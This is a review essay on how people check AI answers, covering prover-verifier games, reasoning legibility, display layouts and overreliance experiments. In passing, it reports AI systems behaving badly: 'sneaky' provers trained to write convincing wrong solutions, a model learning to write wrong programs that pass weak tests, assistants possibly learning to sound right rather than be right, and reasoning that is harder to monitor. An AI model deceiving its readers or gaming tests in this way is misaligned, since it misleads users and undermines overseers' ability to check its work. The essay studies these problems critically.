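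OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions to one math problem changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky solution gave five times nine as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age and reached 75 with no arithmetic errors, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted it.

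The method also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was ten times smaller, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read.

### What people could check, and at what cost

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half of the solutions were right. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had almost 16,000 judgements.

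The researchers first tested a prover trained only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as they did with those from a less heavily trained model. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as those of the model before any of this training. The game therefore made the model better at maths without making its solutions harder or easier to check.

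The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. That result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. In the same pilot, the researchers tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier. People did not become significantly better at judging its solutions.

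The prover trained to be readable was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI reports that the game kept half of the accuracy gain from training only for correctness, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

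Whether the readable model is worth its lower accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth one point and a rejected answer nothing. A user who accepts everything from the more accurate model gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A user who checks the readable model perfectly gets 60 right answers and no wrong ones. The second user does better only if each wrong answer loses more than one point. Real users make mistakes when they check, which raises that threshold, but those who can solve the problem some other way after rejecting an answer have more to gain from checking.

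Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was partly avoidable, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the same answer. The solver scored 57.0% on school maths problems, and the rewritten solutions scored 56.9%. The prover in an ordinary one-prover game scored only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. The models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee call a rewriting faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it doesn't describe how the solver reached that answer.

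### Whether newer models write checkable solutions

The right-or-wrong reward that Damani and colleagues extended needs no human rating, because a program can check each answer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as standard for subjects such as mathematics and code. The method removes the incentive to persuade a rater, but Kirchner and colleagues' unreadable prover was trained with the same reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested such training on a range of tasks and concluded that rewarding the outcome alone is not enough to make a model's reasoning checkable. Adding a reward for stated confidence still does not reward the explanation.

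*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek R1 and two other models often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning traces, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' traces were more readable. But training may not be the only cause of the illegibility. When *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test.

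Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models partial traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. According to the abstract, the highest-performing models' traces rank lowest on this measure, but the results in the paper's table are more mixed. The two most accurate models ranked 11th and 9th, while the next two ranked 1st and 3rd. Across all 12 models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). The researchers used only traces that led to right answers, so this score does not directly measure how easily a reader could find an error. They found some evidence that it predicts how well weak models can verify traces in mathematics and logic.

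Most users care more about final solutions than traces, and the newer evidence on solutions is more encouraging. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared models' solutions to 382 competition problems, mostly using another language model as the judge. The most accurate models scored highest on four of the five quality measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and relied least on heavy calculation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Models could change their style when asked, but this often made their solutions somewhat less accurate, so some legibility tax remains.

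Petrov and colleagues compared only correct proofs, because models that failed to solve a problem often wrote wrong proofs that looked elegant. Their results therefore show which models' correct proofs are well written, but not whether readers would notice errors in a wrong proof.

Another approach is to reward a model both for being correct and for resembling human work. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) explains that when a model fixes faulty code, imitating people produces small, familiar changes that do not reliably work, while rewarding correctness alone ignores how people write code. Its combined method kept the accuracy and stayed closer to human solutions. Familiar writing is not necessarily checkable, though the solutions people judged accurately in Kirchner and colleagues' study also came from a model that had learned from human-written mathematics.

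Developers describe their training in fairly general terms. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 preview that its reasoning models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. For GPT-6 Astra, it lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among its alignment improvements, which could mean grading for correctness, approval or readability. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's own tests found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Those tests concern the reasoning trace, which users may see only in summary.

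### From small models to everyday assistants

Concluding from Wen and colleagues' experiment that chat assistants learn to fool their users requires three assumptions. The first two are that raters miss errors that matter and that users miss the same ones, and both are plausible for long documents and complicated programs. The third is that sounding right is easier to learn than being right, but the repaired reading experiment suggests that this is often false when the model has the information it needs. The risk is probably greatest for questions that are too hard for the model, where a persuasive argument may be the only way to earn a reward.

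Verifiable rewards do not remove the risk entirely. In the programming experiment, the training reward came from two automatic tests rather than human ratings, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed them. A developer whose tests are incomplete could get the same result with a much stronger model.

The evaluators also differed from everyday users. Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 they first hired, including people who simply agreed with the model, so everyday users might miss more errors. But everyday users can take longer than three minutes and look for other sources.

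Kirchner and colleagues' method has only been shown to work on school maths with known answers, and it relies on people being able to check what a small model can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying models' outputs either uses the checking to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. The 45-second judgements are some evidence that fallible people also benefit, but they concern problems whose solutions contain everything a reader needs to check them.

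For many questions, following the explanation is not enough to check the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines legibility as how well a person can follow the reasoning, regardless of its quality. An assistant could give a very legible explanation of why the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* has a crocodile on its bow, but the reader would still have to look at the ship to check that the crocodile is there.

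## Laying out the steps so that errors can be found

Even when a reader has everything needed to check a solution, as in school maths, finding one bad step among several good ones can be hard. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a different layout makes that easier. (This is not the Zhou whose experiments on expressions of certainty appeared earlier.)

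### Four displays of one problem

One of their problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. The room is 60 by 120 inches, or 5 by 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. A solution that converted inches to feet by dividing by 10 instead of 12 would make the room 6 by 12 feet and give an area of 72 square feet.

The plain-text display shows the question, the written steps and the answer, with the faulty division somewhere in the middle. The other three displays put the question on the left, above a short summary of its quantities, and the solution on the right. Each quantity has its own colour wherever it appears.

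The first of these shows the solution one written step at a time, and the reader moves through it with buttons. The second turns the solution into pseudo-code, with lines such as "width in feet = width in inches / 10". The reader runs through the code with playback controls, and a list of values updates line by line. The third draws a graph in which boxes hold the quantities and arrows stand for operations. An arrow would lead from 60 inches to a box with 6 feet, and arrows from the width and length would meet at a box for the area.

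Zhou and colleagues used 500 solutions, 450 of them with a planted error. There were nine kinds of error, including wrong unit conversions, missing steps and invented facts. The 125 students, nearly all undergraduates, each judged ten solutions using one display, with no time limit. Anyone who marked a solution as wrong also had to name the faulty step.

| | Plain text | Highlighted steps | Pseudo-code | Graph |
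|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step named | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per problem | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, though the highlighted steps only just passed the threshold (p = .047 and .045). The three did not differ significantly from one another, so the graph may have come first by chance. No two of the four displays differed significantly in response time, although the abstract says the interactive ones led to faster responses. The paper prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = .004) for judgements, faulty steps and times, which looks like a copying mistake, but it gives separate results for the comparisons between pairs of displays.

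### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. Someone who marked all ten as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. A display could therefore raise scores just by making people more suspicious. Randomly marking 79% of solutions as wrong would have matched the plain-text score, and marking 95% as wrong would have matched the graph score.

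The second row of the table is better evidence because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would usually miss the faulty one. On this measure, the graph's lead over plain text grows from 12 points to 19, and readers' suspicion alone could not produce that increase.

The experiment provides little evidence about how people judge right solutions, because each display had only about 31 judgements of them. These solutions matter most in ordinary use. If an assistant gets 95 of 100 such problems right, catching errors 12 percentage points more often would stop about 0.6 more wrong answers per 100 problems, while a one-point rise in false alarms would lead people to reject about one more right answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the interactive displays promote more appropriate reliance, but supporting that conclusion would require knowing how often people rejected right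 solutions with each display.

The students also knew that their job was to find errors, and the problems come from a collection written for schoolchildren. They could have worked out the bathroom's area themselves and compared answers. No group saw an answer without a solution, so it is unclear how much any of the displays helped beyond what the students could do on their own.

It is also unclear which feature helped. The three interactive displays all had the two panels, the summary and the colours. Only the pseudo-code display did not reveal its steps one at a time, and people did about as well with it as with the highlighted steps, so revealing them that way was probably not essential.

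### Colours that link a solution to the question

An earlier technique, Highlighted Chain of Thought, partly inspired the matching colours. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts where the solution used them. Each fact appears to the reader in the same colour in both places.

They tested this on 63 students, who each judged ten answers to maths or reading questions. Half of the 120 answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them, so the experiment isolates the effect of highlighting. Students had two minutes per question and could not use scratch paper.

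| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Discrimination (points) | 51.0 | 39.3 |
| Seconds per question | 62.4 | 47.3 |

Highlights made people about a quarter faster, but also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 17 points, and acceptance of right answers by 6. The paper gives no significance tests, but the spreads it reports allow a rough estimate if the two groups were about the same size. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about 1% of the time for wrong answers and about a third of the time for right ones. The abstract's claim that highlights help people recognise right answers therefore has much weaker support than its warning about wrong ones.

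The scoring may have exaggerated the harm from highlights. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as rejected when a student ran out of time, so each timeout on a wrong answer counted as a caught error. The group without highlights was slower and presumably ran out of time more often. Even if timeouts caused the whole gap between the groups on right answers, the same rate of timeouts would explain only about 3 points of the 17-point gap on wrong ones. But people may run out of time more often when an answer is wrong, and the paper does not report how often timeouts happened.

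Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's judgements overall, by about 3 points, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights raise overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But with highlights they would also accept more wrong answers, 4.5 in every 100 answers instead of 2.8.

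The wrong answers that people accepted suggest why. In one reading question, a kicker scores field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, then one of 37 yards to end the game. The model highlighted the first two and answered 2, but the correct answer is 3. A reader who followed the highlights would find that everything in the answer came from the passage, and might never look at the sentence that wasn't highlighted. In a maths answer, the model gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097, an error that highlighting could not reveal.

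### Self-contained steps

Another approach is to write each step so that a reader can check it separately. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had the model Llama 3.3 70B divide its solutions into steps, each with a labelled goal, premises and partial result. Clicking on a part highlights the earlier parts it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can write a correction at that step, and the model redoes the rest.

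In an online experiment, 37 people used this interface and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step solutions. Everyone judged four answers to school maths problems, two right and two wrong. People rated the interface significantly higher than the ordinary solutions for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). Those who used it judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw the ordinary solutions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

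A note on group sizes points to a larger problem, which is that only 13 of the 37 people with the new interface caught at least one of the two wrong answers they were shown, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary solutions. A gap that large would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten. Those 13 people could have caught at most 26 of their group's 74 wrong answers, so the group accepted at least 65% of them. The other group's overall accuracy implies that it accepted at most about 64%. Among people who caught an error, corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time with the new interface and 60% without it, but these figures come from very few people.

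Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits. The structured responses were about three times as long, partly because each step had to repeat its context. Making each step easier to check can therefore make the whole solution harder to check. The two groups also read different solutions, so the errors may not have been equally hard to find.

To keep out people using other tools, the study dropped 36 of its 122 recruits for copying text from the questions or answers at least twice. Some of those 36 may have been checking the answers elsewhere.

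### Plans, subquestions and templates

Lim and colleagues compared six ways of organising solutions generated by GPT-5. The table covers four of the six: plain steps, a series of subquestions, a plan followed by its execution, and a general template applied to the problem. The other two were a direct answer and a majority vote over several solutions. Each of 50 students saw all six versions of the same problem, some with a planted error.

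| | Plain steps | Subquestions | Plan first | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed an error | 22 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 26 of 27 |
| Named the right step | 21 of 22 | 19 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 12 of 23 |
| False alarms | 2 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 4 of 23 |
| Votes for most helpful | 11 | 11 | 13 | 7 |

Students noticed over 90% of the errors in every format, probably because they could compare a faulty version with correct versions of the same problem, whereas an ordinary user has only one version. The formats differed mainly in how often students identified the step containing the error. On that measure, the gap between plain steps and plan-first solutions is too large to be due to chance, but subquestions did about as well as plain steps. The differences in false alarms could all be due to chance.

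The evidence that people preferred formats that were worse for finding errors is weak, since the plan-first format beat plain steps by only two votes. The plan-first errors may also have been ambiguous. None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in that format chose the intended type of error, while about half of those who found it in plain steps did. A mistake in a plan can reappear when the model carries the plan out, which would leave two steps that a reader could reasonably name as the faulty one.

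Students also rated whether they would verify each solution before a real decision, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). The direct answer averaged 1.84, and the other five formats averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. People seem more willing to check an answer when there is less reasoning to read, similar to how Theta's readers asked more questions about bare answers.

### Judging a claim piece by piece

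A reader can also work through the steps before seeing the assistant's verdict. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* with 233 people who judged ten claims using passages from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 had split each claim into three parts. For example, it split a claim about a trade agreement into the claims that the agreement is a treaty, that it extends the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it. A second model then judged the parts.

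All participants gave a first verdict, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their own. The AI was right on seven claims. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and a second also saw its three steps. A third group judged each part themselves before seeing the AI's verdict and steps. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each passage was. The first two rows of the table average the paper's results for each claim.

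| | Verdict only | AI's steps shown | Judged each part first | Also rated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right advice | 86.5% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 66.0% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Discrimination (points) | 20.5 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 6.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |

People who saw only the AI's verdict did significantly better than each of the other groups. Showing the AI's steps raised agreement with wrong advice by almost 10 points. When people started with the right verdict and the AI disagreed, they kept their verdict 73% of the time if they saw only the AI's verdict, and 47% of the time if they also saw its steps.

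Judging each part first removed the extra agreement with wrong advice but also made people reject more correct advice. Across the three cases where the AI was misleading, the two groups agreed with it equally often, although the abstract says this workflow can do better than a single judgement in such cases. The workflow helped with a claim about a moth (26% of people were right, against 9% without it) but hurt with one about the Orient Express (15% against 33%). When people also rated the passages, they found the task significantly more mentally demanding and were no more accurate.

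He and colleagues also split the people who had judged each part into two halves, based on how accurately they judged the parts. The more accurate half got 70% of the full claims right, and the other half got 58%. The researchers take this as a sign that the workflow helps people who consider the steps carefully. But accuracy depends on ability as well as care, and even the more accurate half did no better than people who saw only the verdict.

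### What a layout lets a reader check

Faster reading makes checking easier only if people still find the errors. By that standard, the graph is the most promising of these layouts. It shows which quantities each step uses, so a reader can test one step without searching the text. In one problem where Nguyen and colleagues' readers accepted a wrong answer, Arash has ¥90 towards a ¥420 festival and a club pays a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's ¥84 but didn't subtract it, so it answered that Arash still needed ¥330 instead of ¥246. The highlights correctly linked the answer to the facts in the question. In a graph, no arrow would lead from the ¥84 to the final answer, which would make the omission visible.

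A summary of the question's numbers should help in a similar way, because the reader can check each step against it. However, if a model writes both the summary and the solution, it may omit the same fact from both. If the third field goal were missing from both the summary and the graph, only someone who reread the passage would find it.

Some features organise the text without giving the reader anything new to test it against: labels such as "goal" and "premise", a plan placed before the working, and a list of the AI's own verdicts on parts of a claim. In these experiments, they made an interface seem more useful or increased agreement with the AI, but did not help people judge its answers. Colours alone belong in this group too, because they show where a fact came from but not whether the solution used it properly or left another out. Colours may still be useful as part of a graph, but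 nobody has tested the graph without them.

Software can also look for errors. *ReasonDiag*, the interface in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), marks suspect steps in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps it affects. Clicking a red step opens an explanation of what is wrong with it. This could save readers much searching, as the colour-changing path did in the maze experiments, but the warning in those experiments was never wrong. If a program misses errors, readers may treat every unmarked step as correct and check less than they would without it.

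## Counterarguments, pauses and other interruptions

A clear layout makes errors easier to find, but only for readers who look for them. Some designs try to make people look by showing an argument against the answer, delaying the answer, or asking people for their own answer first. These interruptions often lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but it is harder to achieve this without also making them reject right ones.

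### An argument for each side

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of counterarguments with GPT-3.5. Its 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 factual claims, half of them false. The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written using Wikipedia and meant to fool others. One group had no help. Another saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search program, a third saw GPT-3.5's verdict with a short explanation, and a fourth saw both. The last group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 always worked from the ten paragraphs, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

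The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly. Discrimination here means how much more often their judgements matched GPT-3.5's verdict when the verdict was right than when it was wrong. It is calculated the same way whether or not people saw the verdict.

| | No help | Passages | Explanation | Both sides | Passages and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
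| Correct when the verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |
| Discrimination (points) | 10 | 33 | 22 | 29 | 30 |

Over all the claims, people were right 74% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanation, 73% with passages and 59% with no help. They took 1.0 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

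The two-sided explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims GPT-3.5 had got right. Both changes were statistically significant. Weighted by how often GPT-3.5 was right, accuracy with the two-sided explanation works out at about 69% overall, which is no higher than with the one-sided explanation or the passages. Discrimination was 7 points higher than with the one-sided explanation, but with 16 people per group this difference could easily be due to chance.

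The counterarguments may not have caused the improvement. People in the two-sided group never saw GPT-3.5's verdict, so they could not defer to it, and hiding the verdict alone might have had the same effect. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers of the two-sided explanation did see the model's answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 also wrote weak arguments for the wrong side. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Arguing against this claim, GPT-3.5 counted proposed missions as visits and wrote that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. Sometimes it argued for the side it was supposed to oppose. In 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgements, people said both explanations had reached the same answer. A stronger model would probably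 make fewer of these mistakes, leaving readers with fewer clues to the right answer.

Even GPT-3.5 could sometimes write plausible explanations both for and against a claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time, with 2,326 wins. One explanation repeated that he was third, and the other correctly put him fifth. Neither explanation shows which rank is right, so a reader would have to look it up.

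### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a quick judgement before they act on it. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

For each pictured meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

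| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, with no significant differences among the three. When the AI was wrong, people who used them still found the right ingredient far less often than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also did slightly worse when the AI was right. The table implies that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. Discrimination therefore rose from roughly 8 points to 19, which is a real improvement but still low.

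This task suited the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates on the plate, so anyone who compared its ingredient list with the picture could see what was missing. A 30-second wait is less likely to help someone who has nothing to check the answer against.

According to the abstract, people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The ratings differed less than this suggests. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance, and the difficulty ratings were almost identical. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked or trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. That may be partly because people who miss an error have no reason to complain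 about it.

The researchers also concluded that forcing designs mainly benefit people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong about a meal, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 2% of the time without a forcing design and 11% of the time with one. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. But the two groups improved almost equally at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

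Later researchers have tried asking questions instead of imposing a wait. Before writing a long document, some assistants show a plan of their steps, which users can check for misunderstandings. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered quiz questions about the plan's assumptions. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

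In the abstract, the researchers write that the quiz about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance. The quiz group accepted faulty work significantly less often than the what-if group, but not significantly less often than the group with no questions. The quiz group also gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but it was significantly less accurate than the group with no questions in a statistical model that adjusted for the task and for people's traits.

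In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often prompted participants to return to source material they had skipped, which is the kind of checking a forcing design should encourage. But the main experiment gives no good evidence that this checking helped participants catch more errors.

### The price of caution

A general warning can reduce overreliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning makes them reject, at random, a quarter of the answers they would have accepted. They now accept 60% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen by 15 points, but discrimination, the gap between the two rates, has also fallen, from 20 points to 15. The warning would look like a success in an experiment that measured only overreliance.

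How much caution is worth having depends on how often the assistant is right. Take a two-choice question, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. If an interruption lowers acceptance of right answers by *x* points and acceptance of wrong answers by *y* points, and the assistant is right with probability *p*, then accuracy rises only if

(1 − *p*)*y* > *px*.

An interruption may lower people's accuracy by *x* points when the assistant is right and raise it by *y* points when the assistant is wrong. If the assistant is right half the time, overall accuracy improves only if *y* is greater than *x*, which means discrimination must improve. If it is right 90% of the time, *y* must be more than nine times *x*. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the two-sided explanation lowered accuracy by 14 points in the first case and raised it by 21 in the second, so it would beat the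 one-sided explanation only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. In the meal study, people lost about 5 points and gained 19, which puts the limit at about 79%. The AI there was right 75% of the time, close to the limit, and overall accuracy barely changed, as one would expect. These limits treat every mistake as equally bad, so they are too strict where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

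In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three interruptions, measuring both how people followed bad advice and how they rejected good advice. Each of 400 people answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A second group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group saw an argument or calculation without the answer, so they had to work out which answer it supported. A control group saw the advice unchanged.

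The table covers only cases where people's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

| | Advice alone | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| LSAT: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
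| LSAT: discrimination (points) | 10 | 27 | 14 | 21 |
| Jars: followed good advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: followed bad advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| Jars: discrimination (points) | 19 | 21 | 22 | 0 |

On the LSAT questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting each significantly reduced overreliance. People also followed right advice less often, but those drops were not statistically significant. Neither design significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice. On the jars, leaving out the answer made people ignore both good and bad advice. They had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many apparently didn't think it was worth the effort.

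The plain disclaimer, the simplest of the three, was the exception. On the LSAT questions, it significantly improved the balance (p = .04) without making people follow correct advice less often, and it took them hardly any extra time. The same line appeared under correct and incorrect advice, so it gave people no information about which advice was correct. If the effect is real, it presumably came from people reading the argument more carefully.

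The disclaimer's effect may not last or carry over to other tasks. The result comes from two LSAT questions and one of several comparisons, and the disclaimer made little difference in the jar task. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. Displays of the model's confidence avoid this problem in principle, because they vary from one answer to the next.

Doctors show the same trade-off when an answer looks better supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy on medical questions from 71% to 83% with a language model's help. When they judged that at least one of the cited sources supported the model's answer, they followed right advice much more often (77% against 34%), but they also followed wrong advice much more often (65% against 8%). The gap between the two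 rates, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was 12 points with apparent support and 26 without it. Because the physicians rated the sources themselves, some may have seen support in a source because they already believed the answer.

Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can also have a drawback. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients, with help from a version of GPT-4. One group could use it from the start, while the other wrote their own assessment first, then received the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two.

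Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85% on average, and those who answered before using it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that used the AI from the start scored significantly higher, by 8.9%. The AI alone scored 87%, while physicians without it scored 75%. Sticking to a first answer can reduce accuracy more when the adviser is that much better.

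The second opinion may also not have been independent. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but saw signs in the transcripts that the answers influenced its analysis. A system could avoid this by recording the AI's answer before giving it the user's. The trial used written cases in a one-hour online session, which is closer to professional work than a puzzle is, but it cannot show how doctors would respond to such a step with every patient.

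### Interrupting only when trust is extreme

If some people trust an assistant too much and others too little, the same interruption will not suit both. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that changes its behaviour according to the user's current level of trust. They recruited members of the public to answer two-option school science questions, and doctors to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms.

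Each person worked through 30 problems. They first gave their own answer, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence and could change their mind. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. That rating determined what happened on the next problem:

| Trust rating | What the person saw with the next AI answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | An explanation supporting the answer |
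| 5 to 8 | The answer and confidence only |
| 9 or 10 | Reasons why the answer might be wrong or, in a separate test, a 10-second pause |

A preliminary study suggested that doctors can err by trusting an AI too much or too little. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

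GPT-4o wrote the explanations. For a child with a hoarse voice, a fever and a recent cold, the AI correctly suggested acute laryngitis. The supporting explanation described these symptoms as typical of laryngitis. In the counter-explanation, GPT-4o kept the diagnosis but added that pain around the right tonsil might point to tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

The researchers looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They measured "total inappropriate reliance" by adding the share of right advice people rejected to the share of wrong advice they accepted. This total is 100% minus discrimination, which is the share of right advice accepted minus the share of wrong advice accepted. A general loss of trust therefore lowers the total only if rejection of wrong advice rises more than rejection of right advice.

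Supporting explanations at moments of low trust reduced the total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and on whether the AI overstated its confidence. Accuracy in those cases rose by 10% to 19%. Counter-explanations at moments of high trust reduced the total by 19% to 36% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Both the doctors and the members of the public benefited. The widely quoted "up to 38%" is the best result for moments of low trust, and the effect over a whole session was smaller.

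Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate. When people answered science questions with an overconfident AI, those who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than those who never saw any.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses only on the science questions. Making people wait 10 seconds before their final decision reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, they showed the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer appeared. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra thinking, and showing it did not help.

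Part of the benefit of the supporting explanations may also have come from the 15 seconds that people who saw these explanations had to wait before answering. No group had the same wait at moments of low trust without an explanation.

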